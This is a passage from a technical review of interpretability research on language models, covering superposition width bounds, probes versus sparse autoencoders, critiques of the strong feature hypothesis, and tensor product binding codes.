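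Garg and colleagues prove that if the reading must be linear and strengths lie between −1 and 1, a width of order k² log m is enough and a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. The hidden constants depend on ε. The lower bound holds only when ε exceeds √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is about 0.07 for ten active features out of a million.

A simple construction gives the sufficient width. Each feature gets a random direction of length 1, which also serves as its probe. If no two directions have a dot product above ε/k, then k active features can shift a reading by at most ε in total. Random directions satisfy this once d is about (2/μ²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)), where μ = ε/k and δ is the probability of failure. The width therefore grows as k² when ε, m and δ are fixed.

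It is harder to show that no cleverer arrangement can do much better. The products wᵢ·fⱼ form an m × m matrix with rank at most d and diagonal entries that must be close to 1. By a theorem of Alon, such a low-rank matrix must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. The same applies to any large enough subset of the features, so each such subset contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem from graph theory then implies that there are many interfering pairs, and that some probe responds to at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so when those k features are active together, the reading is off by more than ε.

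Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound, for k below √m, to on-off features that a probe only has to classify correctly. The bound therefore still holds when the probe is followed by an offset and an increasing function such as a ReLU, as in the encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder. In the antipodal pair, the ReLU reduced the average error but failed when both features were active, and these theorems require the probe to work in every case.

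A probe for one feature has to be perpendicular, or nearly so, to the directions of the other features, but it doesn't have to resemble its own feature's direction. If f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (1, 1), the probe (1, −1) reads the first feature perfectly and the probe (0, 1) reads the second, although neither probe matches its feature's direction. Garg and colleagues construct codes in which each feature's direction is almost perpendicular to its own probe while all the feature directions nearly coincide. Such codes need long vectors, because if all directions and probes have lengths close to 1 and the tolerance is small, each probe must line up with its feature. Without these conditions, adding a probe's weight vector to the activations may not be the same as strengthening the feature it reads.

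The theorems allow the number of readable features to grow exponentially with the width when k is fixed. But Garg and colleagues observe that a following layer with d₂ neurons contains only d₂ linear probes. The layer can therefore read out only a small selection of these features individually. The theory does not yet describe what else the layer does with them.

### What changes for a typical set of features

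A guarantee for every set of k features may be stricter than a network needs, since some sets might never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one set of active features in advance, draws the feature directions at random, and asks how often reading along those directions fails. Without noise, the chance that any of the m readings is off by ε or more is at most δ when

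d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

so a width of order k log m is enough. The interference from k active features is a sum of k small terms with random signs. These partly cancel, and the sum grows like √k instead of k. The squared dependence on k in the theorem for every set comes from ruling out sets in which they all have the same sign.

For a million features with ten active, a tolerance of one half and a failure probability of 1%, Vompa's formula gives a width of about 1,500. The random construction of Garg and colleagues needs a width of about 26,000 to cover every set of active features. With 100 active features, the widths are about 15,000 and 2.6 million.

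| Features | How they are read | What must work | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|
| m independent, always varying | Linear | Every combination | m |
| m, at most k active | Nonlinear sparse search | Every set of k | Order k log(m/k) |
| m, at most k active | Linear | Every set of k | Order k² log m |
| m, at most k active, random directions | Linear | One given set, with high probability | Order k log m |

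The two results about linear reading don't conflict. In any particular layer, some sets of k features can still fail under Vompa's conditions, and the theorem doesn't identify which ones. The theorem also assumes that the strengths are independent of the directions. Training could break this assumption by either separating or aligning the directions of features that often occur together. Vompa's simulations, with 40,000 trials per setting, agree with the predicted failure rates when failures are rare, but they use random directions too. Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

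None of this helps with a dense code. If half of the features are active on a typical input, k is m/2 and Vompa's formula requires a width greater than m, whereas giving each feature its own dimension would require only m.

### Many readable properties, few factors

Probes can read many more properties from a layer than the layer has variables, so the number of readable properties does not show how many variables there are. Suppose a layer stores the latitude and longitude of cities linearly. A probe can read "north of Madrid", "in the south-east" and any other property whose boundary is a straight line on the map. If no three of the N cities lie on a line, a straight line can divide them in N² − N + 2 ways, which is 9,902 for 100 cities. A researcher who tested enough properties could therefore report thousands of readable ones in a layer with two variables.

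Requiring the properties to be uncorrelated would remove most of this duplication, since two dimensions cannot hold more than two uncorrelated quantities that are perfectly readable. In a wider layer, some duplication could remain. For example, 12 independent factors equal to +1 or −1 have 66 pairwise products, each +1 when the two factors agree and −1 when they differ. These products are uncorrelated with one another and with the factors. If a nonlinear layer makes all the factors and products readable, probes will find 78 uncorrelated properties, although only 12 quantities vary independently. Including products of three or more factors raises the total to 4,095, which a layer with that many dimensions could hold.

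A layer can hold at most d factors, but probe results don't establish a minimum. To show that a layer holds 78 factors, one would have to show that the 78 properties can take any combination of values. This is difficult with natural text because topics, styles and grammatical forms tend to occur together.

### Gaussian factors have no preferred axes

Suppose a researcher knows that a layer contains two independent factors and wants to find them without naming them first. This may be impossible even with unlimited data. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂. Now define

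u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Suppose an activation vector is x = af₁ + bf₂, where a and b are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Then u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2 are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The same vector also equals ug₁ + vg₂, where g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and g₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2. If f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular and of equal length, so are g₁ and g₂.

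When the probability of a combination of factors depends only on z₁² + z₂² + …, rotating the axes by any angle leaves the distribution unchanged, however many factors there are. No statistical method can therefore identify the original axes from the activations. Principal component analysis fails because the variance is the same in every direction. The L1 norm doesn't help either, because its average is the same for any set of perpendicular axes. A probe will still find a direction for any named property that is a linear mixture of the factors, but the researcher's choice of label determines which direction it finds.

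Equal variance matters if the directions must be perpendicular and have length 1. If z₁ varied more than z₂, the cloud would be longer along f₁, and principal component analysis would find that axis. The Gaussian shape also matters. If z₁ and z₂ are each +1 or −1, the cloud consists of the four corners of a square. After a rotation by 45 degrees, exactly one of u and v is 0 at each corner, so they are uncorrelated but no longer independent. Independent component analysis uses this dependence to find the original axes. Sparse features are also far from Gaussian, because most of their values are zero, and sparse dictionary learning uses this to find them.

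The shape of a feature's distribution also affects whether superposition is optimal. Shi and colleagues describe a simplified toy model by Scherlis and colleagues in which features can share dimensions in the optimal solution only if their kurtosis is above 3, the Gaussian value. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a centred feature divided by the square of its variance. A feature that is on 5% of the time has a kurtosis of about 18. A factor that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has a kurtosis of 1, so it gets either a whole dimension or none.

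Real activations are unlikely to be exactly Gaussian, but if a dense code is close to Gaussian, the choice of factors would be partly a matter of convention. The rest of the model could still treat particular axes differently. If the next layer applies a ReLU to u and never to z₁, u is the better unit for explaining the computation, but the activations alone would not show this.

### Probes and autoencoders on new combinations

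A probe that has found a stable reading of a concept should still work when the concept appears in new combinations. Under superposition, even a perfect training score doesn't guarantee this. For example, suppose three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and two are active at a time with strengths between 0 and 1. The training data contain the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the label is whether a₁, the strength of feature 1, exceeds one half. A probe with w·f₁ = 1 and w·f₂ = 0 is right on every training example. But w·f₃ = −1, because the three directions add up to zero. On the new pair (1, 3), the probe's output is therefore a₁ − a₃, so strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.2, which is below one half and therefore wrong. If strengths are uniformly distributed, accuracy falls from 100% on the training pairs to 62.5% on the new pair. A sparse search would still succeed, because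 only one combination of two non-negative strengths produces each such point.

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this systematically on artificial data. They drew strengths between 0 and 1 for k active features and compressed them into fewer dimensions with a random matrix. The label was whether the strength of the first feature exceeded one half. In training, the first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list. When it was absent, the active features came from the whole list. The test data paired the first feature with features from the second half. An active feature from the second half therefore reliably indicated a "no" label in training, but no longer did so in the test.

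Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared a supervised linear probe, four kinds of sparse autoencoder and FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the feature strengths of each activation vector separately. FISTA repeatedly adjusts all the strengths to reduce the reconstruction error and shrinks them towards zero, typically for 100 to 300 rounds. One version used the true feature directions, and another, DL-FISTA, learned them from the data. The researchers then trained the same type of simple classifier on the strengths from each method.

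Given the true directions, FISTA reached an accuracy of about 97% on new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations still contained the information and a sparse method could recover it. DL-FISTA, which has to learn the directions, reached 92% with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With more features, it learned the directions badly and fell behind the probe. At 10,000 features, the correlation between its recovered feature strengths and the true ones was about 0.3. The sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over a probe on the raw activations at any size.

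With 100 features, ten of them active, and 47 dimensions, the correlation for DL-FISTA rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples, but the autoencoders didn't catch up even with more data. Two of the four autoencoder designs kept about 90% of their latents active, so only about a tenth of the features they detected were really present, which is no better than guessing when ten features in 100 are active.

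An autoencoder could fail because its one-pass encoder picks the wrong atoms or because the atoms themselves are wrong. To test which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's atoms and replaced its encoder with the iterative algorithm FISTA. Recovery hardly improved. The atoms had the correct lengths but often pointed in the wrong directions, with cosine similarities to the true directions between 0.33 and 0.93 depending on the design. They conclude that learning the dictionary is the main bottleneck, and that the autoencoders' failures are not evidence against superposition.

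That conclusion is sound for their artificial data, which they built to be sparse. To suggest that language models are in the same position, they calculate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical layer has 4,096. They get these figures by setting the unknown constants in the theorems to 1. For these values, the lower bound for graded strengths also applies only to tolerances above 2.2, although no strength exceeds 1. The example illustrates how the two requirements diverge, but we can't use it to determine which features are readable in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

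Their tests on real models measured accuracy on eight text classification tasks, using texts that contained no deliberately new combinations of concepts. On Pythia-70M, classifiers averaged 92.21% with either raw activations or autoencoder latents, and 92.38% with DL-FISTA. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, the averages were 95.62% for raw activations, 94.63% for the autoencoder and 95.79% for DL-FISTA. DL-FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight Gemma tasks and the raw activations on six, but its average lead over the raw activations was under 0.2 points for both models. Slightly better classification doesn't show that the activations are sparse, because recoding a dense vector could also help a classifier.

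Vompa tested whether nonlinear reading helps by replacing a model's activations with reconstructions and measuring how much its prediction loss rose. In Alibaba's language model Qwen3-4B, a one-pass autoencoder with 32 active latents raised the loss by 0.100, while a version that chose its latents one at a time raised it by 0.041. A different iterative method, run for 16 rounds, raised it by 0.132. Some nonlinear searches can therefore find a better short description of these activations than a single pass does, but not all do.

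Testing a linear probe on combinations of concepts withheld from its training text could help distinguish the two hypotheses. If a layer holds no more than d factors in linearly independent directions, a probe trained on sufficiently varied examples should keep working when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. If the concepts are in superposition and only a nonlinear decoder can separate them, the probe should fail on some of those combinations, while a sparse search with a good dictionary should succeed. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, no public benchmark yet withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts.

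## Arguments against treating features as atoms

Many experiments test whether a model stores a particular property along a direction. A positive result does not show that directions are the atoms of the whole system, in the sense that a complete list of them would describe everything the model does. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned that larger claim in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*.

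### Smith's weak and strong hypotheses

Smith's weak hypothesis is that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, and his strong hypothesis is that they represent all or the vast majority this way. He separates both from what he calls the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction has a single meaning people can understand without studying the rest of the network.

Together, the strong hypothesis and the monosemanticity assumption imply that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. Some safety proposals depend on this. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, suggested checking whether each of a model's features is safe, which works only if the catalogue has no gaps. Smith thinks many researchers would hesitate to defend the strong hypothesis if someone spelled it out, but that they assume it in their methods. He works on sparse autoencoders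 and says they can be useful even if the strong hypothesis is false.

Even ordinary concepts are hard to reconcile with the monosemanticity assumption. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether a network should give "greyhound" its own direction or treat it as a variation on "dog". Other variables may have no meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, and if a model kept such a counter along a direction, we could not learn its purpose from sample texts. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but had a narrower role in the texts that activated them most.

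Defenders of features as atoms can answer that monosemanticity comes in degrees. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script with a clearer meaning than the most similar neuron, and Smith accepts that some atoms are more monosemantic than some neurons. This is a good reason to prefer latents to neurons, but a complete catalogue would require every atom to be intelligible.

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily bring more understanding. Anthropic's researchers trained one with 34 million latents and speculated that the model might have orders of magnitude more features. But as Smith notes, following Leo Gao, a wide enough dictionary could have an atom for every data point, which would reconstruct the data perfectly without explaining anything about how the model works.

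### What a count of confirmed directions can show

Smith thinks that considerable evidence supports the weak hypothesis, but that more evidence of the same kind would not establish the strong one. Researchers have mostly found directions using methods that can only find directions. A linear probe can only return a direction, and a sparse autoencoder describes every activation vector as a sum of directions plus a residual. A feature in another format would show up as a failed probe, a group of puzzling latents or reconstruction error, and researchers could easily blame any of these on a poor method.

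We can't estimate what share of all features are linear by counting the features found to be linear, because researchers tend to test features that are easy to name, and there is no complete list to sample from at random. If there were, and 1,000 randomly chosen features all turned out to be linear, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all features were not.

Evidence for linear representations depends on which features researchers test. Lee and colleagues describe a study of two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, in which Merullo and colleagues found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but not for relations between words that rarely do, such as a company and its chief executive. Even if exceptions to linear representation were rare, they could still be important to how the model works.

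A commenter on Smith's essay gave a theoretical reason to expect models to represent properties as directions. If a layer can combine properties freely, each property can have its own part of the space. If the model then has to make a yes-or-no decision about a property, the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary represents that property. Smith replied that the question is ultimately empirical, and that the best reason to believe in linear features is that people have found many robust examples. The commenter's argument would also apply to the factors of a dense code, so it supports linear readability but not sparse atoms.

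Another commenter tested steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Many concepts did not steer well, which the commenter took as weak evidence against the strong hypothesis. The evidence is weak because the tests may have used the wrong directions.

### Knowledge without an explicit item

Language models can recall many facts for which researchers have found no latent. This may be because most latents remain undiscovered, but Smith points out that this conclusion assumes a model must store each fact as an explicit item. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who attacked the same assumption about minds in *Styles of Mental Representation*. A representation is explicit if some part of the system stands for the thing represented, as a cell in a spreadsheet does. Knowledge is tacit if the system behaves correctly although no part of it stands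 for the rule it follows.

The argument for tacit knowledge appeals to a regress. Suppose a chess player finds legal moves by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player still has to work out which moves are legal in the picture, which is much the same problem. If each such step required another explicit representation, the process would never end, so at some point the system must produce the right move without consulting one.

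A small network could have 64 inputs, one for each square where a knight might stand, and 64 outputs, one for each square it might reach. If a weight of 1 connects an input to an output whenever a knight can make that move, the resulting 336 connections produce every legal knight move on an otherwise empty board. Every activation stands for a square, while the rule that a knight moves two squares in one direction and one to the side exists only in the pattern of weights.

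A defender of the atomic view can reasonably reply that a full description lists both the features and the connections between them, but this means that a catalogue of features is not complete by itself. Smith suggests that circuits may be the primary objects, and that features may be a by-product they sometimes produce. Saying that a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" describes the format of the result but not how the model computes it. A latent that responds only to the letters of the Arabic alphabet needs a very different explanation from one that is also sensitive to grammar.

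His other example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Some of its reasons for preferring one chess move to another may be readable from the network's evaluation of the position. But much of its strength comes from the search, so the reasons may be spread over the positions it examined. The system must explicitly represent its choice somewhere, but not necessarily the reasons for it. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, and uses AlphaZero only to show that tacit computation exists.

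However, tacit knowledge is not evidence for a dense code. The knight network has exactly one active input at a time, which is the sparsest possible code. A supporter of dense coding would not find the rule among the layer's factors either.

In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thinks that versions that include monosemanticity probably always failed because of the regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, one can ask how the feature understands it. He finds it more defensible to claim that directions are the model's main internal format while leaving open what they mean, though he is sceptical of that too. A defender might answer that a feature doesn't have to understand anything, because its meaning comes from how later layers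 use it. That avoids the regress, but it means activations alone cannot establish what a feature means.

### Structure in the data and structure in the model

In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research make a general argument against studying activations in isolation. They distinguish features of the activations, which are the parts that describe the activation vectors most compactly, from features of the model, which are the parts that its computation uses. To make the second idea more precise, they imagine the model as a graph, with a node for each feature and a line wherever one feature helps compute another. The model's features are the ones that make this graph as simple as possible.

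Their argument starts from the fact that a layer's activations are transformed inputs, so they inherit statistical patterns from the data. Real data contain far more patterns than a model of limited size can learn to use. A method that analyzes only one layer's activations may be unable to identify which patterns the model uses, so it is likely to report some that the model doesn't use.

For example, suppose a model adds two numbers, x and y, treats them as unrelated, and would add any pair equally well. If y happens to equal x² throughout the data, the activations lie on a parabola, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model represents this curve.

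A model may also divide up a pattern differently from an autoencoder. If activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, each of an autoencoder's 500 latents might cover a short segment. The model's later layers might instead respond to 100 directions that distinguish some stretches of the curve finely and others coarsely. The activations alone don't show which description the later layers use. Chughtai and colleagues found latents that each cover a segment of a curve in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The model uses this curve to store each token's position.

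Other structure is a by-product of the model's arithmetic, as when a layer of ReLU neurons approximates x². Suppose ten neurons compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 9), and the output is the first value plus twice the sum of the other nine. For x = 3, the first three neurons give 3, 2 and 1 and the rest give 0, so the output is 3 + 2 × (2 + 1) = 9. The output is exact for whole numbers from 0 to 10 and off by at most 0.25 in between. As x grows, the activations follow a bent path through all ten dimensions, but the output depends only on their component along the direction with weights 1, 2, 2, …, 2. Chughtai and colleagues expect that neither principal component analysis nor an autoencoder would find this direction.

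We can look directly at the output weights of a network this small, so Chughtai and colleagues imagine a larger layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each. An average neuron then helps to compute 20 functions. Each function may have only one useful direction in the ten-dimensional space of its neurons, and these spaces overlap. An autoencoder might find many latents that almost make sense but seem to affect the next layer in very complicated ways.

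Some evidence suggests that the worry is realistic. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores fail to separate trained transformers from random ones. A random network has learned nothing, so any meaning its latents have must come from the text and the architecture. Shi and colleagues cite a related finding by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. These results show that a high score is poor evidence that a trained model uses its latents, though they do not show that the model ignores them.

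### Interventions, weights and other remedies

Several commenters replied that researchers can test a feature by changing it. If removing or strengthening a direction changes the output as expected, the model probably uses something along that direction. In the addition example, the model could still add if researchers moved its activations off the parabola, which would show that the parabola plays no part in the computation.

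Chughtai and colleagues agree that interventions provide some evidence, but they ask how a researcher would know what the model should do after one. They also doubt that an intervention can distinguish the model's own feature from a similar direction. For instance, if a later layer reads one direction, pushing the activations along another direction 30 degrees away still has 87% of the effect.

One commenter questioned how much it matters whether we find the units the model itself uses. If an autoencoder finds "red square" and "red circle" while the model uses "red", we can add up the effects of the two latents to get the effect of "red", and we still learn which concepts the activations contain. The reply was that the same defence would justify studying individual neurons, which describe the activations exactly. If we have to use the later computation to reassemble the model's features,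 activations alone are not enough. This reply has less force when we only want to monitor for a topic than when we want to explain how the model reaches an answer, because any direction that reliably detects the topic is enough for monitoring.

Researchers can give a decomposition method more information about the model. A commenter who tried the squaring example observed that the derivative of the output with respect to the ten activations always points in the useful direction. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders, which fit one dictionary to several layers, also use more than one set of activations. But if a layer only rotates the plane in which a curve lies, both methods would still split the curve into segments, even though the layer doesn't use the curve's shape. Chughtai and colleagues accept this criticism of the standard versions of both methods.

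Another proposal is to decompose the weights directly into simple circuits, without first decomposing the activations. The weights contain the model's entire functional structure and do not depend on which texts a researcher chooses. But there are far more weights than activations. A matrix connecting two layers of width 1,024 has over a million entries, while an activation vector has 1,024. Someone also still has to look at the inputs to interpret the weights, because a classifier that separates A from B could have the same weights in a harmless application and a dangerous one, depending on what A and B are.

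Looking for a single dictionary may be a mistake. Suppose a model stores 1,000 cities in a 50-dimensional space whose axes stand for attributes such as size, wealth and climate. One circuit looks up a particular city's mayor, while another estimates house prices from wealth alone. The lookup is simple to describe in terms of cities, and the estimate in terms of attributes. We can't add the two descriptions together, because each already accounts for the whole activation vector.

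None of these examples proves that activation-based methods must fail. When a commenter pointed this out, Chughtai and colleagues agreed that they had no conclusive argument and said this was why they did not put "is doomed" in their title. Another commenter argued that activations are a good place to start because a layer contains all the information the model needs to make its prediction.

### Whether any result could count against features

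A more basic complaint is that nobody can refute a claim about features while the word has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that researchers use "feature" to mean a direction that varies with some property, an atom in an autoencoder's dictionary, or a component of a circuit. The paper attributes this ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

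The meaning of individual features is just as unsettled. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some latents may represent whole propositions, such as that a piece of code is unsafe, or attitudes such as goals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes an argument by Williams that the confusion comes from mixing up a representation's vehicle, such as a direction in activation space, with its content, such as being in Arabic.

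Because "feature" is ambiguous, a defender can explain away a variable that isn't stored along a single direction by denying that it is a feature, dividing it into many features that are directions, or allowing features to have more than one dimension. Elhage and colleagues suggested that a feature might be a property to which any sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. That definition excludes any property that networks always represent in some other way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes how counterexamples refuted the one-dimensional version of the linear hypothesis, after which its supporters clarified what they meant.

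Clarifying a hypothesis after a counterexample can be legitimate, provided the new version still rules something out. Lee and colleagues argue that the strong hypothesis can be refuted, and cite language models that appear to store the days of the week in a circle. They find the weak hypothesis much harder to refute. If it is only that some features are linear, no number of failures can refute it, because a single confirmed direction is enough to make it true.

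One proposal is that every claim about a feature should specify the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset. "Gender is linear" is too vague by this standard. One study tested whether a direction turns "king" into "queen", while another looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. A positive result in one doesn't imply a positive result in the other. Two well-known theoretical results in favour of linear representations apply only to a model's last layer, so they can't justify claims about earlier layers.

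Smith and one commenter on the essay also discussed how to test the strong hypothesis separately from monosemanticity. The commenter thought that existing techniques couldn't distinguish a model without atoms from one whose atoms mean nothing to people. Smith replied that a mechanism with a clear function that is hard to express in terms of directions would count against the hypothesis. The commenter asked whether a model's ordinary nonlinear layers weren't already examples. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward interpretation, but said that the toy models of 2022 had raised the possibility that directions could explain those layers too.

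Smith also drew a testable prediction from stronger versions of the hypothesis. If a model has a fixed set of true features, a sufficiently wide or well-tuned autoencoder should converge on them. He knew of no evidence that this happens, even in toy models. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem supports the prediction when an exact sparse decomposition exists, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that autoencoders can miss the true directions even in artificial data made from sparse features. A failure to converge could therefore mean either that there are no atoms or that the autoencoder can't find them. Measurements of sparsity in language models are ambiguous in the same way unless the method has worked on artificial data of comparable size and sparsity.

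### The defence from usefulness

One can defend the atomic picture without claiming it is literally true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the linear representation hypothesis as an approximation that is useful in some settings, not as a universal law. In his later review, Smith likewise describes sparse autoencoders as tools for exploration and debugging that give an approximate picture. He thinks this use is better than searching for a model's true variables.

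A comment on his essay led to a comparison between features and the "holes" physicists use to describe some semiconductors. Holes are missing electrons that behave like positively charged particles. Features could likewise be convenient units for describing a more complicated system. Physicists rely on holes because calculations with them make accurate predictions, so features would have to do the same.

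An approximation also has to be good enough for its purpose. A list of known features can help a researcher find out why a model gave a strange answer, even if most features are missing. But showing that a model has no dangerous feature requires a complete list, or at least a way of knowing what the list leaves out. Explained variance is a poor guide to completeness. If a variable contributes 1% of the variance in the activations, a dictionary that explains 99% could omit it, yet the next layer could still give it a large weight and the model's output could depend on it. Mendel has also argued that the arrangement of the feature directions carries information that a list of separate features leaves out.

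The defence would also fail if the approximation were inaccurate on the inputs that matter. Chughtai and colleagues report that the features an autoencoder finds depend heavily on its training dataset. A dictionary trained on ordinary text may therefore be least reliable on unusual inputs, which are often the most important for safety. Researchers can check this by testing whether interventions on the same latents still have the predicted effects on new kinds of text.

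Finally, usefulness is a reason to prefer sparse atoms only if they work better than simpler alternatives. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that sparse codes did about as well as raw activations in text classification tests. Those tests favoured probes, however, because the researchers already had labels for the properties they wanted to detect. Autoencoders have a clearer advantage when nobody knows which property to look for.

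## Codes that bind words to roles

A complete list of the concepts in a sentence can still leave out how they fit together. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three concepts. If each concept adds its own direction to the activation vector, both sentences get the same vector, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. Thorpe's semi-local code had the same problem with a red circle beside a blue square.

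*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) illustrates binding with a small network that learns to reverse lists, turning 2, 1, 7 into 7, 1, 2. A code that recorded only which numbers were present would give 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 the same vector, and no network could reverse both lists correctly from it. Adding a vector for each position would not help, because the sum would contain the same three numbers and the same three positions regardless of the order of the numbers.

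### Binding by multiplication

In the late 1980s the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It treats a structure as a set of items, called fillers, in positions, called roles. Each filler has a vector v and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product is a matrix that contains every entry of v multiplied by every entry of r. The code for the whole structure is the sum of these matrices, one for each filler-role pair.

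As a small example, let the fillers be v(2) = (1, 0), v(1) = (0, 1) and v(7) = (1, 1), and let the roles be r(1st) = (1, 0, 0), r(2nd) = (1, 1, 0) and r(3rd) = (0, 1, 1). Each pair of a filler and a role gives a matrix with two rows and three columns.

| Bound pair | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in first place | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 in second place | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 7 in third place | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
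| Sum for 2, 1, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |

The same steps for 2, 7, 1 give the rows (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1), so the two lists now have different codes, although their plain sums are both (2, 2).

We can find which number is in second place by unbinding, which means taking dot products with a dual vector whose dot product is 1 with r(2nd) and 0 with the other two roles. Here the dual vector is u(2nd) = (0, 1, −1). Its dot products with the two rows for the list 2, 1, 7 are 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 1 = 1, which gives (0, 1), the vector for 1. For 2, 7, 1 they are 1 − 0 = 1 and 2 − 1 = 1, which gives (1, 1), the vector for 7. Using r(2nd) instead of u(2nd) on the first list would give (2, 3), a mixture of several numbers. Dual vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. Unbinding is linear, so a linear probe can perform it.

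### Fitting the code to trained networks

In 2019 McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky asked whether networks arrive at such codes without anyone building them in. Their method, which Zhang and McCoy also use, trains a separate encoder to imitate a network's activation vectors with the formula

x ≈ W vec(v₁r₁ᵀ + v₂r₂ᵀ + …) + b

where vec writes the matrix out as one long list, and W and b convert that list to the width of the layer. The researchers supply the filler-role pairs for each input. Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the squared error is as small as possible.

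Zhang and McCoy first applied this to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. They trained three kinds of recurrent network to copy or reverse lists of six numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 20. The encoder explained an average of 94% of the variance in the networks' final states (R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99). When they gave the encoder's version of each state to the network's decoder, it produced the correct list 99.97% of the time. Every answer was right even where R² was only 0.83, so the decoder did not need the variance that the encoder missed.

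Their second dataset has 29,645 sentences like "the actor will see the chef", built from five verbs and 77 occupations that can be subject or object. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. For three large language models, the researchers used the last layer's activation vector at the full stop, which tends to summarise the sentence. R² was lower for these models, at 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B.

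These sentences differ only in three words, so the activation vector depends on nothing else. If the fit found the best available sum, the 26 to 36% of the variance left unexplained in the lower figures must come from interactions. For example, the contribution of "chef" as the object would depend on the subject or the verb, which a sum of bound pairs cannot represent. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks keep a separate code for how features combine, but 95.5% of the correction in the first version of Claflin's model came from linear terms, which a larger ordinary autoencoder might also learn.

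A good fit is still informative, because the formula can easily fail. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of assigning roles to letters in networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists. Roles that count positions from both ends worked for every kind of network tested, with an average accuracy of at least 97%. Roles that count only from the left failed for recurrent networks trained to reverse. Giving all letters the same role, which amounts to a plain sum, failed on all three tasks but worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. Defining each letter's role by its neighbours worked less well than counting from both ends, even though it uses 729 roles instead of 21. Extra parameters therefore do not explain the good fits.

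Researchers have to choose the roles in advance, and roles that fit well may not be the ones the network uses. For example, roles that give a word's position from both ends include its position from the left, so they will also fit a network that counts only from the left. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, the subject is always the second word, so the fit cannot distinguish a code for grammatical subjects from a code for second words. When McCoy and colleagues varied the sentence structure, roles based on word order fitted the vectors at the full stop considerably better than roles based on grammar. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues had an encoder learn the roles itself, but neither of the 2026 papers does this. Several other binding schemes can also be rewritten as a tensor product followed by a linear map, so a good fit does not favour Smolensky's version over them.

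### Four methods from one equation

Zhang and McCoy argue that four common ways of studying activations work because of this structure. For each method, they derive the formula's prediction, build a version of the tool directly from the fitted encoder, and compare it with the ordinary version.

Additive analogies work because shared terms cancel. In the expression ⟨2, 1, 7⟩ − ⟨3, 1, 0⟩ + ⟨3, 5, 0⟩, the last two lists share a 3 in first place and a 0 in third. These cancel, leaving the difference between a 5 and a 1 in second place. Adding that difference to the vector for ⟨2, 1, 7⟩ gives the vector for ⟨2, 5, 7⟩. With the recurrent networks' own vectors, the result was closest to the vector for the correct list in 99.2% of cases. Offsets calculated from the encoder did at least as well, and they require running the network on one list rather than three.

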